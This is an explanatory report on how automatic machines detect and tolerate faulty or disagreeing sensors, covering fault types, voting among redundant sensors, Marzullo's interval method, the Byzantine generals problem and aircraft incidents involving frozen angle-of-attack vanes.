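# How machines decide when their sensors are faulty or disagree

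## How does a machine come to act on a wrong reading?

Suppose a controller reads a thermometer in a house's living room once a minute. It switches the boiler on if the reading is below 20 °C and off if it is 20 °C or above. One evening the thermometer sticks at 17 °C. Every minute the controller correctly finds that 17 is below 20, so it keeps the boiler on, and by midnight the room has reached 29 °C.

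Most automatic machines share this basic design. A sensor turns a physical quantity such as temperature or pressure into a signal, a computer works out what to do, and an actuator (a motor, a valve, a relay) does it. Autopilots, driver-assistance systems and spacecraft have many more sensors than the boiler and do far more computation, but they have the same weakness, which is that a wrong reading usually has the same form as a right one. Engineers study this problem as fault tolerance and dependability, and much of their work is catching wrong readings before an actuator acts on them.

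### From the sensor to the actuator

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a robot's operation as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. The sensor's reading is converted into digital form and used to estimate the state of the world. A decision rule then turns that estimate into a command for the actuator. A false value can enter at any of these points.

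A wrong reading can start at the sensor, because sensors respond to more than their target. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a flux-gate compass, which responds strongly to magnetic north but also to the steel in buildings, so much that it is often useless indoors. The compass outputs a single signal that doesn't show how much of it came from the Earth and how much from the steel.

Next, a converter turns the signal into a whole number, and software scales that number into degrees or metres. If the scaling constants belong to a different model of thermometer, every temperature comes out wrong but looks as precise as a correct one. Designers often add a validity flag to the value, but the flag only changes for faults that somebody wrote a check for.

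A small fault can grow in the state estimate, the machine's running best guess at its current situation, which it builds from many readings over time. An inertial measurement unit, the device that tracks motion in phones and aircraft, uses gyroscopes to work out which way is down, subtracts gravity from the measured acceleration, and adds up what remains to get velocity and then position. If slow gyroscope drift tilts the estimate of "down" by one degree, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity is wrongly counted as acceleration. After a minute, the position is off by roughly 300 metres, and the position figure alone does not show that the gyroscope caused the error.

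The decision rule then discards most of the remaining uncertainty. A rule that checks whether the temperature is below 20 degrees gives the same result for a reading of 17 whether the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree or to five degrees, unless the designer has made the uncertainty an input to the rule.

When the actuator acts, the world changes, and the next reading should show the change. This feedback lets the controller correct for many disturbances, such as an open window, but it can only correct the reading. If a thermometer still responds but reads 3 °C low, a controller set to 20 °C will hold the reading at 20 °C and the room at 23 °C, and the display will show no error.

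A machine can also act on a reading that is out of date, because its parts run at different speeds. In the drone that Gammelli and colleagues use as an illustration, the map of the surroundings updates about twice a second and the flight controller about 200 times a second. Each part uses the most recent output of the others. If the mapping program hangs, the planner keeps using the last map unless the system checks the map's age.

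### Fault, error and failure

The standard terms come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error, typically a defect in a part. An error is the wrong value or condition that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the system no longer delivers correct service. In the house, the corroded contact in the thermometer is the fault, the 17 in the controller's memory is the error, and the boiler heating a hot room is the failure.

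Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the system's boundary. To the thermometer's manufacturer, sending out 17 in a warm room is a failure, while to the controller it is an external fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which the failure of one component becomes a fault for the next. In this way, a bad contact in the thermometer can cause the controller to heat a room that is already warm, which raises the heating bill.

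Many faults never lead the machine to act wrongly. When the room really is at 17 °C, the stuck thermometer is right and the fault is dormant. In July, with the heating off, the wrong number sits in memory but has no effect. An error that is present but undetected is called a latent error, and this one will still be there when the heating comes back on in October.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) repeats much the same definitions from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, but extends "fault" beyond them to include fog and glare, which corrupt a camera's output without breaking the camera. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

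### What a bad sensor sends

If *v* is the true value and *m* the measured one, the measurement error is *m* − *v*. No sensor's error is always exactly zero. The table lists the main ways the error becomes large or misleading, where *t* is time.

| Type | What arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | *m* = *v* + a constant | A bathroom scale shows 2 kg with nobody on it |
| Drift | *m* = *v* + an offset that grows with *t* | An ageing gas sensor reads a little lower every month |
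| Stuck value | *m* = the same number whatever *v* does | A fuel float jams at half full |
| Spike | *m* jumps far from *v* for a moment | A loose connector sends an engine temperature from 90 to 300 °C for one sample |
| Dropout | No *m* at all | A camera cable comes out and the pictures stop |
| Delay | *m* at time *t* = *v* at some earlier time | A radar gives the gap to the next car as it was half a second ago, 10 metres out at a closing speed of 20 m/s |
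| Wrong label | *m* for one quantity = *v* for another | A mechanic swaps two plugs and the left wheel's speed arrives as the right wheel's |

Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, give a longer list of ten fault types, each written as a formula. Their additions include a wrong scale factor, extra noise, and saturation, where the output flattens at a limit. The types can also overlap. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) notes that a bias can be left over from an earlier drift, and it models a detached cable as a wave that quickly dies away, so a disconnected sensor can still produce readings for a while.

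The same symptom can have different causes. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses range both when its laser diode ages and when there is fog (Possenti and colleagues' survey), and a technician can fix only the diode. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces bad data to sensor wear, communication outages, maintenance, lost synchronisation and preprocessing mistakes, so a machine can receive bad readings even when the sensor itself works.

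The types of fault seem fairly well established, but how often each occurs is much less certain. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues note in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* that few sensor faults are on record and that particular faults are difficult to produce on purpose, so researchers simulate them. Windmann and colleagues chose the severities in their tests to allow comparison, rather than estimating them from field data.

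### Signalled failures, silent failures and healthy disagreement

How a machine responds often depends less on the type of fault than on whether anything marks the reading as bad. If the thermometer's electronics detect a broken wire and send an error code, the controller can at least stop using the value. *Tureis* (2026), a study of smart-home sensors, makes a related distinction between fail-stop faults, which shut the sensor down, and non-fail-stop faults, in which the sensor keeps sending incorrect data. A shutdown is usually easy to detect if the software checks for missing data and does not reuse the last reading.

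In this report, a silent failure is when a component delivers wrong data marked as valid, with no alarm. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and use "silent failure" for a component that sends nothing at all.

A sensor can fail silently because a wrong value can still be plausible. A check that room temperature lies between −10 and 50 °C will catch a spike to 300 but not a thermometer stuck at 17. Brandt and colleagues studied a program that estimates heart rate from six channels of wrist-sensor data. A constant offset on one channel, the blood-volume pulse, caused substantial errors in the estimate. They tested six kinds of model in all, across several domains, and each did worse under at least one fault setting than a baseline that always predicts the average.

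Two sensors can also disagree when neither is faulty. A thermometer by the window shows 17 °C and one above the radiator shows 23 °C, and both are correct about the air around them. On ice, a car's wheel sensors may report 40 km/h while satellite positioning reports 10, because the wheels are spinning faster than the car is moving. Replacing a sensor will not help. The mistake is to treat both numbers as measurements of one quantity, such as "the temperature of the house" or "the speed of the car", and the remedy is to work out what each sensor measures and which quantity the decision requires.

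### False alarms and missed detections

A machine that checks its readings needs a rule for when to reject one. Any such rule can reject a good reading, which is called a false alarm, or accept a bad one, which is called a missed detection.

Suppose the householder puts a newly calibrated thermometer next to the old one, and the controller rejects the old one's reading whenever the two differ by more than some threshold. While both work properly, the differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The old thermometer then develops a bias of 1.5 °C, and the scatter stays the same.

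| Threshold | Good readings rejected | Biased readings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 31.7% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 °C | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 °C | 0.3% | 50% |

At one reading a minute, the tightest threshold gives about 457 false alarms a day and the loosest about 4, but the loosest also accepts half of the biased readings. Loosening the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Smaller faults are harder to detect. With a bias of only 0.5 °C, the middle threshold would accept 84% of the bad readings. The same trade-off arises when a machine compares a reading with a model's prediction (the difference is called a residual) or takes a vote among several sensors.

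Better data can reduce the error rates in both columns at once. If the controller compares averages of four readings, and the scatter is independent from minute to minute, the standard deviation halves. A threshold of 0.75 °C then rejects 0.3% of good averages and accepts only 0.1% of biased ones. However, averaging delays the decision and can hide brief faults. A one-minute spike of 2.5 °C shrinks to about 0.6 °C in the average and will usually pass.

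All of these percentages assume that errors follow a bell curve. Gammelli and colleagues warn that engineers often make this assumption for convenience. They give the example of a sonar that overestimates distance when its pulses hit certain materials. Its errors cluster around two values instead of one, so a false-alarm rate calculated from a single bell curve would be wrong.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

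Once a check has caught a fault, the machine must respond. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that writers on cars used the terms for these responses inconsistently. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, they proposed definitions based on the safe state, meaning any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and goes to a defined safe condition. A fail-operational system continues at full performance despite the fault. In between, a fail-degraded system continues safely but below its normal performance, which is commonly called a degraded mode.

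Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with purely electronic steering and two motors on the steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a mechanism makes it go limp, so motor A on its own is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the torque the car requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. The label therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and Stolte and colleagues also insist that it holds only for a stated combination of faults. The same steering may have no safe way to respond if both motors fail.

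The safe response also depends on the surroundings. Switching the boiler off is safe in April but may burst the pipes in January, and an airliner at cruising height has no safe "off" state. A silent failure triggers none of these responses, because the controller continues in its normal mode.

### Angle of attack

The angle of attack is one aircraft measurement that passes through this whole chain. *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* (Campbell, 2019), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as the angle between the relative wind (the oncoming air) and the wing's chord line, which runs from the front edge of the wing to the back. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft with its nose 5° up that is descending along a path 10° below the horizontal has an angle of attack of roughly 15°.

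Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value. Beyond that value the wing stalls, meaning that the airflow separates from its upper surface and lift drops. Aircraft computers use the angle because it indicates a stall more directly than airspeed does. Stall speed changes with the aircraft's weight and how tightly it is turning. The critical angle also changes, for example with flap position and ice, and the warning system has to allow for that.

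A common sensor for angle of attack is a vane, a small winglet on the side of the fuselage that swings to line up with the airflow. Its shaft turns a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose output gives the shaft's position. The air data computer corrects that signal because the fuselage bends the airflow and the vane flexes under load. The corrected angle goes to the stall warning and other systems. The Boeing 737 has two of these vanes, one on each side of the nose, and their readings can differ when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, even if both vanes are healthy.

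The angle also affects other measurements. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the avionics manager Nate Bement explains that a faulty vane can cause errors in the airspeed and altitude data shown to pilots and used by the flight controls. Campbell notes that stall warnings on most commercial aircraft also depend on airspeed or Mach number (speed relative to that of sound), so a failure in the pressure sensors used to measure them can make the warning erratic even when the vane is working perfectly. Airliners rarely display the angle itself, so a crew facing a stall warning may have no direct way to see the value that triggered it.

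## How many sensors does it take to find the faulty one?

Suppose the left vane on a Boeing 737 reads 5° and the right reads 20°, a gap far too large for slightly sideways flight to explain. At least one vane must be wrong, but the readings don't show which. The true angle may be 5° with a faulty right vane, or 20° with a faulty left one, and both situations produce the same readings. Any fixed rule, such as "trust the left vane" or "trust the lower reading", will be right in one situation and wrong in the other. Sailors had the same problem with ships' clocks, and an old adage advises taking one or three chronometers to sea, but never two.

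A second sensor is still useful if the machine can stop safely. Suppose a factory press has two guard sensors that fail independently, each working through a shift with probability 0.99. Both work with probability 0.9801, so a press that stops whenever they disagree will stop on about 2% of shifts, twice as often as a single sensor would fail. It acts on a wrong value only if both sensors fail and their wrong values match, which happens on at most one shift in 10,000. Most failures that would go unnoticed with a single sensor therefore stop the press instead.

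### Three sensors and a vote

If at most one of three sensors is faulty, the two healthy ones agree and the faulty one differs from them. The machine uses the value that the two share and keeps working, which engineers call masking the fault. In general, detecting up to *f* faults takes *f* + 1 sensors, so that at least one healthy reading differs from the bad ones. Outvoting *f* faults takes 2*f* + 1, because the healthy sensors must outnumber the faulty ones. After a three-sensor machine discards one sensor, the next fault makes the remaining two disagree, and the machine can't tell which is right.

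Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, calculated how much a two-out-of-three vote gains. Let *R* be the probability that one unit works throughout a mission. All three work with probability *R*³. Exactly one can fail in three ways, each with probability *R*²(1 − *R*). The vote gives the right answer in all these cases, so its reliability is

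*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

For *R* = 0.99 this is 3 × 0.9801 − 2 × 0.970299, or about 0.9997. A single unit fails on one mission in 100, and the trio fails on about one in 3,400. The improvement is smaller with less reliable units, and with bad enough units the trio is less reliable than a single one.

| Reliability of one unit | Reliability of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9997 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 |
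| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.37 | 0.31 |

The last row is for a mission as long as a single unit's mean time to failure, assuming a constant failure rate. By then, two of the three units have often failed. The trio's mean time to failure is one sixth shorter than a single unit's. Voting therefore helps on missions much shorter than the life of the units, or where technicians replace failed units promptly.

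The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the units fail independently, as Lyons and Vanderkulk assume. A single event such as icing can disable all three sensors, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If this had a 0.001 chance of happening, it would cause over three times as many failures as the formula predicts for *R* = 0.99.

The formula also assumes a perfect voter. A single voter with a reliability of 0.999 would reduce the 0.9997 to 0.9987, and most of the remaining failures would come from the voter. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore triplicated the voters too, and divided the computer into modules with votes between them. A computer with only a 37% chance of surviving its mission had a 95% chance when divided into 67 modules, which took about 3.2 times the original hardware. The highest achievable chance was 98.8%, with about 1,000 modules and six times the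 original hardware. Adding more voters beyond that point reduces reliability.

### What the vote should return

Lyons and Vanderkulk's modules produced ones and zeros, so two healthy modules gave identical outputs. But healthy sensors rarely match exactly, so the designer has to decide what counts as agreement. For example, three thermometers in one room might read 20.1, 20.3 and 35.0 °C.

| Rule | Result | Result if the outlier rises to 1,000 °C |
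|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | None, since no two readings are equal | None |
| Majority within 0.5 °C, then average the pair | 20.2 °C | 20.2 °C |
| Average of all three | 25.1 °C | 346.8 °C |
| Middle value | 20.3 °C | 20.3 °C |

One faulty sensor can shift a plain average by any amount. With three sensors and one fault, the middle value always lies between the two healthy readings or equals one of them. If two sensors are faulty, the middle value is still the healthy reading when one faulty sensor reads too high and the other too low. The average is more precise when all three sensors are working. If each thermometer has independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the average of three has a standard deviation of 0.29 °C and the middle value 0.33 °C. That seems a small loss of precision in exchange for protection against an outlier.

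Majority voting within a tolerance is more complicated than the table suggests, because two different pairs can each qualify as the majority. With readings of 20.0, 20.4 and 20.8 °C and a tolerance of 0.5 °C, the middle thermometer agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. The software needs a further rule to choose between the two pairs.

### Marzullo's interval method

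These rules treat every sensor as equally precise. Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) describes an alternative where each sensor supplies an interval instead of a single number. A healthy sensor's interval must contain the true value, and more precise sensors supply narrower intervals.

Take the intervals [8, 12], [11, 13] and [14, 15], with at most one faulty sensor. At least two sensors are healthy, so the true value must lie in at least two intervals. The method finds where that is possible:

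1. Sort all the endpoints: 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15.
2. Move from left to right, adding one to a counter where an interval opens and subtracting one after it closes.
3. The counter rises to 1 at 8 and to 2 at 11. It falls to 1 after 12 and to 0 after 13, then rises to 1 at 14 and falls to 0 after 15.
4. Return the span from the first point where the counter reaches 2 to the last point where it still stands at 2.

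The answer is [11, 12], and the faulty sensor is the one that reported [14, 15]. If the true value were in that range, both of the other sensors would be wrong, but the method assumes at most one fault.

The method can also mask a fault without finding it. If the third interval is changed to [12.5, 15], then [11, 12] and [12.5, 13] each lie in two intervals, and the method returns the whole span [11, 13]. No point lies in all three intervals, so one sensor must be faulty, but it could be the first or the third. The machine has a usable range, but a technician needs more evidence to know which sensor to replace.

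A fourth sensor improves the precision. With three sensors and one fault, a very wide faulty interval can make the answer wider than either healthy interval. With four sensors and one fault, each end of the answer lies in at least three intervals. At most one of those three is faulty, so each end lies in at least two of the three healthy intervals. Some healthy interval must therefore contain both ends, and the answer can't be wider than that interval.

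This depends on the intervals being wide enough. Errors that follow a bell curve have no hard limit, so an engineer has to choose a width, perhaps three standard deviations either side. Wider intervals are less likely to exclude the true value and make a healthy sensor look faulty, but more likely to let a biased sensor pass. Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

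### When the voters receive different readings

So far we have assumed one voter with one set of readings. Aircraft and spacecraft carry several computers in case one fails, and each computer may run its own vote. The computers can then get different results even if every sensor is healthy.

NASA's collection *Test Stories* describes how middle-value selection can lead two computers to reject different healthy sensors. Many designs compare each input with the selector's last output, and replace an input that is too far away with the midpoint of the valid range. Suppose the range runs from −30 to 30 and the limit is 1.0. Two sensors read 10.95 and 9.05, and a third wavers between 9.9 and 10.1. Computer A samples the third at 10.1 and outputs that middle value. The 9.05 reading is now too far from the last output, so A replaces it with 0 and still outputs 10.1. Computer B samples the third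 at 9.9, so it replaces 10.95 instead and its output becomes 9.05. The computers can continue to disagree about which sensor is faulty.

A faulty part can cause the same trouble by sending different values to different receivers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described this with a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. The loyal generals must agree on a plan, but traitors among them may send "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another. In a machine, the commanding general is the unit that supplies an input, and the lieutenants are the computers that use it. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

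- All healthy computers use the same value.
- If the input unit is healthy, they use the value that it sent.

With one input unit and two computers, no procedure can guarantee both conditions if any one of the three may be faulty. Suppose the unit is a switch on an aircraft's landing gear that reports "ground" or "air".

In one situation, the switch is healthy and sends "ground" to both computers, but computer B is faulty and tells computer A that it received "air". The second condition requires A to use "ground".

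In another situation, the switch is faulty and sends "ground" to A and "air" to B. B correctly passes on "air", so A has received the same messages as before and must again use "ground". By the same reasoning with the values exchanged, B must use "air". The two healthy computers use different values, which breaks the first condition.

This result implies that tolerating *f* faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants, counting the input unit. If 3*f* participants were enough, three machines could each simulate a third of them. One faulty machine would then account for at most *f* faulty participants, so the three machines could tolerate one fault, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same minimum holds for approximate agreement, using generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. This matters for sensors because their readings are approximate.

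Four participants are enough to handle one fault. The input unit sends its value to three computers, each computer forwards what it received to the other two, and each then takes the majority or the middle of its three values. If one computer is faulty, the other two each hold two correct copies, so they choose the correct value. If the input unit is faulty and sends each computer a different value, all three computers still end up with the same three values, so they choose the same result.

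That result may still be meaningless, because the exchange makes the computers agree on what a sensor reported even if the report is false. A machine that must survive one bad sensor and one bad computer therefore needs redundant sensors as well as an exchange of each sensor's reading. Tolerating one fault takes nine messages for each value, and tolerating two takes seven participants and 156 messages. The computers must also notice missing messages, which requires time limits and roughly synchronised clocks.

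### What signatures change

The impossibility argument depends on computer B being able to misreport what the switch sent. Lamport and colleagues showed that unforgeable signatures prevent this. If the switch signs "ground", a faulty B can't produce a signed "air". If the switch signs both values, A and B exchange them, discover the contradiction and apply the same default. Three participants can then tolerate one fault, and larger groups can tolerate any number. The signature can be simple if it only has to protect against random malfunctions. For example, the switch can multiply the message by a secret odd number and keep only the last 32 binary digits. A malfunctioning computer without the secret number would produce the right signature about once in four billion attempts.

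Engineers who study real hardware are more sceptical. *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004) calls cryptography "not a useful solution to the problem in actual systems". The reason is that a damaged transmitter can produce a voltage about halfway between those for 0 and 1. Driscoll explains in *Murphy Was an Optimist* that receivers have slightly different thresholds, depending on manufacturing, temperature and supply voltage, so one may read the bit as 1 and another as 0.

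Error-checking codes may not catch a signal that two receivers read differently. *"Schrodinger's Probability" for Error-Checking Codes* (2009) points out that both readings can pass the check. In the simplest case, a one-bit message is followed by a check bit that repeats it. If both bits arrive at a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, one receiver may read 1, 1 and accept "1" as valid, while another reads 0, 0 and accepts "0" as valid.

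The theorem still holds, because it assumes that messages arrive as definite values. A real machine needs circuits to make that assumption true. *The real Byzantine Generals* calls such a circuit a Byzantine filter. It converts a doubtful signal into a definite one before a computer passes it on.

### Cases in real hardware

Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers. The best-documented example occurred on 13 May 2008, while technicians were fueling a space shuttle for mission STS-124. None of the shuttle's four main computers was faulty, but one disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the remaining two, and during troubleshooting those two disagreed with each other.

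NASA traces the split to a cracked diode in a unit that sent data to all four computers. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened some bits on the shared cable. The computer with the least sensitive receiver lost them first, and the others followed as the crack widened. NASA says four computers were enough to tolerate such a fault, but the designers of the shuttle's fault-handling software had not handled this type correctly. In a laboratory more than 25 years before Driscoll wrote, a technician fitted the wrong resistors to a shuttle data cable. Signals reflected from the cable's ends, and the four computers split two against two.

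Timing can have the same effect as voltage. Researchers bombarded a controller chip for TTP/C, a data network designed for cars, with heavy ions. Some of the damaged chips transmitted slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message that chips with slow clocks rejected. The network's membership rules then stopped the two groups from communicating. The smaller group was supposed to shut down, but the faulty chip was sometimes in the larger group and kept dividing the remaining chips until the whole system failed. The manufacturer's later chips included better protection against corrupted memory.

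Driscoll concludes from the shuttle case that when computers can vote each other out, a single Byzantine fault can make healthy ones expel one another, so adding computers doesn't help unless the design handles such faults. Driscoll considers it safer to build each computer as a pair of units that check each other and shut themselves down when they disagree, as in the Boeing 777's information management system.

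But self-checking has its own risks. When an Airbus A330 touched down at Taipei on 14 June 2020, its three main flight control computers shut down almost simultaneously. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic braking, and stopped about ten metres from the end of the runway. Each computer had two channels that calculated the same rudder command at slightly different times, and the computer shut down if the results differed too much. Taiwan's Transportation Safety Board found that, as the control rules were changing from flight to ground at touchdown, the pilot's pedal movements pushed the difference past the limit in all three computers.

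In *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, Daniels (2022) attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem. This fits Lamport and colleagues' warning that processors can get different values from a healthy input if they read it while it is changing. In *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, Daniels (2024) interprets another incident as a variant of the problem. One engine's thrust reverser stayed deployed as the crew abandoned a landing, and the aircraft veered left and took off just before the edge of the runway.

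These cases show that Byzantine faults happen, but not how often. The A330 software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without another such event. Driscoll argues that experience is a poor guide here, because safety-critical systems often have to fail less than once in 10 million to a billion hours, and a mid-career designer has perhaps 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. The opposing argument is mainly about cost, since random memory corruption is unlikely to produce the errors a deliberate saboteur would choose, and cheaper protocols can handle many simpler faults. How much protection a vehicle needs probably depends on what would happen to it if its computers disagreed.

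Some newer spacecraft protocols reduce the delay by letting the computers start calculating before they finish agreeing on the sensor data. In tests with guidance software during a dynamic phase of a mission, the shorter delay made the vehicle noticeably more stable. By 2023, engineers had matched or beaten that speed using the redundant switches already in many vehicle networks instead of multi-core processors.

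### Falsified sensors on a moving system

In most of these examples, the redundant sensors measure the same quantity. But a moving machine often has different kinds of sensors, and an attacker may falsify some of them, for example by broadcasting false satellite-positioning signals. *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi, 2014) shows when a computer can still recover the machine's true state.

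The system has a state *x*, such as position and speed, which changes by a known rule, *x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*). The sensors report *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*), where *e* is the falsification. It can take any value, but it affects at most *s* sensors, which stay the same over time. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. The state can be recovered despite any *s* corrupted sensors exactly when the system remains observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed.

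The number 2*s* comes from the same kind of ambiguity as with the two vanes. Suppose removing some group of 2*s* sensors makes the system unobservable. Then two different states, *x* and *x*′, give identical readings on all the remaining sensors. Now suppose half of the removed sensors report what *x*′ would produce, and the other half report what *x* would produce. Either the true state is *x* and an attacker has falsified the first half, or it is *x*′ and the attacker has falsified the second. Both explanations involve *s* corrupted sensors and the same data.

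Conversely, suppose the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed, and two states each explain the data with at most *s* corrupted sensors. Together, the two explanations involve at most 2*s* corrupted sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations and their readings determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

For three thermometers measuring one temperature, this gives the familiar answer that the trio tolerates one corrupted sensor, because any two can be removed and the last still supplies the temperature. When sensors measure different things, their total number matters less than what the remaining ones can still determine. Suppose a computer tracks the position and speed of a trolley moving along a track at constant speed. One position sensor is enough, because the computer can work out the speed by comparing successive positions.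 A speed sensor isn't enough, because it can't show where the trolley started. Two position sensors and ten speed sensors therefore can't withstand one falsified sensor, since removing both position sensors leaves the position unknown. Three position sensors can withstand one without any speed sensors, since removing any two still leaves one position sensor.

The theorem assumes an exact model and no ordinary noise. When there is noise, an attacker can hide a small falsification in it, and the computer can recover the state only approximately. An exhaustive search can also be slow, because with 20 sensors and up to five corrupted, it would have to consider 15,504 sets of five. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster optimisation method, but it doesn't always succeed where the exhaustive search would.

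Yanwen Mao and Tabuada later extended the problem to a network in *Decentralized Secure State-Tracking in Multi-Agent Systems*. Each node has only its own measurements and its neighbours' messages, and an attacker has falsified some of the measurements. Each node tracks a compressed summary of all the network's measurements and reconstructs the state from that, so it doesn't need to collect every raw reading. The attacker in this work does not alter the nodes' messages. If a node sent different summaries to different neighbours, the Byzantine problem would return.

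## How does a wrong reading get past three sensors and a vote?

A vote among three sensors works if at least two of them are right, the voting rule can handle whatever the faulty one sends, and the computer applying the rule is sound. Each of these conditions has failed in flight, on aircraft designed with backups for this kind of problem.

### When the majority is wrong

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. The crew were to check its systems before the airline returned the leased aircraft to its owner. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack vanes. According to FlightGlobal, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without protecting the vanes, and water had entered at least two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the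 Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed fixed until the end of the flight.

The crew later slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude to test the protection that keeps the wing from stalling. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay level, so the true angle rose while two vanes kept sending the old one. Because the two frozen vanes had stuck at similar angles, their readings agreed with each other, and the protection did not work. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

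The crew did not know that ice had blocked the vanes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the final report. BEA's *Hands across the sea* (2011) describes the crew as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Pilots who are checking a protection should be ready for it to fail.

Six years later, two frozen vanes had the opposite effect. Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao for Munich in rain on 5 November 2014. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident investigators, vane 1 stuck at 4.2° at 07:56 and vane 2 at 4.6° a minute later, as the aircraft climbed through about 19,500 feet in air at −35 °C.

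At first this had no visible effect. But the angle limit for activating the protection falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises, and the aircraft was accelerating as it climbed. By 08:03 it had reached Mach 0.675 and the limit had fallen to 4.2°, while the flight control computers were using a frozen angle of about 4.5°. With the autopilot on, the protection activates only when the angle is one degree above the limit. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and switched the autopilot off, which removed that margin, so the protection activated immediately and lowered the nose.

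The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back, up to three quarters of its travel. The nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, after losing roughly 4,000 feet.

During the upset, the computers also rejected the third vane, which was the only one still working. They compare each angle with the mean of all three and reject any that differs by more than a threshold. Suppose the true angle was 2°. The frozen vanes would read 4.2° and 4.6° and the working vane 2.0°, with a mean of 3.6°. The working vane would be 1.6° from the mean, and the frozen ones 0.6° and 1.0°. As the true angle moves away from the frozen pair, the working vane reaches the threshold first. Even before the computers rejected it, the third vane served only as a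 check, because they calculated with vanes 1 and 2 whenever both passed the comparison.

The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew confirmed that the airspeed was correct, found no procedure for their situation, and reset two other computers without effect. They then exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who had received the three angles automatically. A fault message on board pointed to vane 3, and the technicians first suggested switching off the air data unit connected to it if necessary. The crew switched the unit off, saw no change, and switched it back on.

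At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and five minutes later that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59. The flight control computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only unit 1 and changed to a degraded mode called alternate law, which turned the protection off. Unit 1's vane was frozen, but its reading no longer made the computers lower the nose. The crew could release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

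A month later, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units in this situation. It warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the nose from dropping. The European regulator, EASA, made the procedure mandatory the next day.

### How much a shared cause matters

Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula for a two-out-of-three vote assumes that sensors fail independently, but vanes on the same aircraft can fail together because they are exposed to the same rain and washing.

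Suppose each of three channels, meaning a sensor and its electronics, has a 1% chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two channels fail is 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three together:

- The shared cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
- Each channel also fails independently with probability 0.0095, so at least two fail this way with probability 3 × 0.0095² − 2 × 0.0095³, or about 0.00027.
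- The total is about 0.00077, or roughly 0.0008.

The vote therefore fails about 2.6 times as often as the formula for independent failures predicts, even though 95% of each channel's failures are independent. The table repeats the calculation for a majority vote of five channels and for three channels that are ten times as reliable.

| System | Failure probability, all independent | Failure probability, 5% shared |
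|---|---|---|
| Three channels, 1% failure each | 0.00030 | 0.00077 |
| Five channels, 1% failure each | 0.00001 | 0.00051 |
| Three channels, 0.1% failure each | 0.000003 | 0.000053 |

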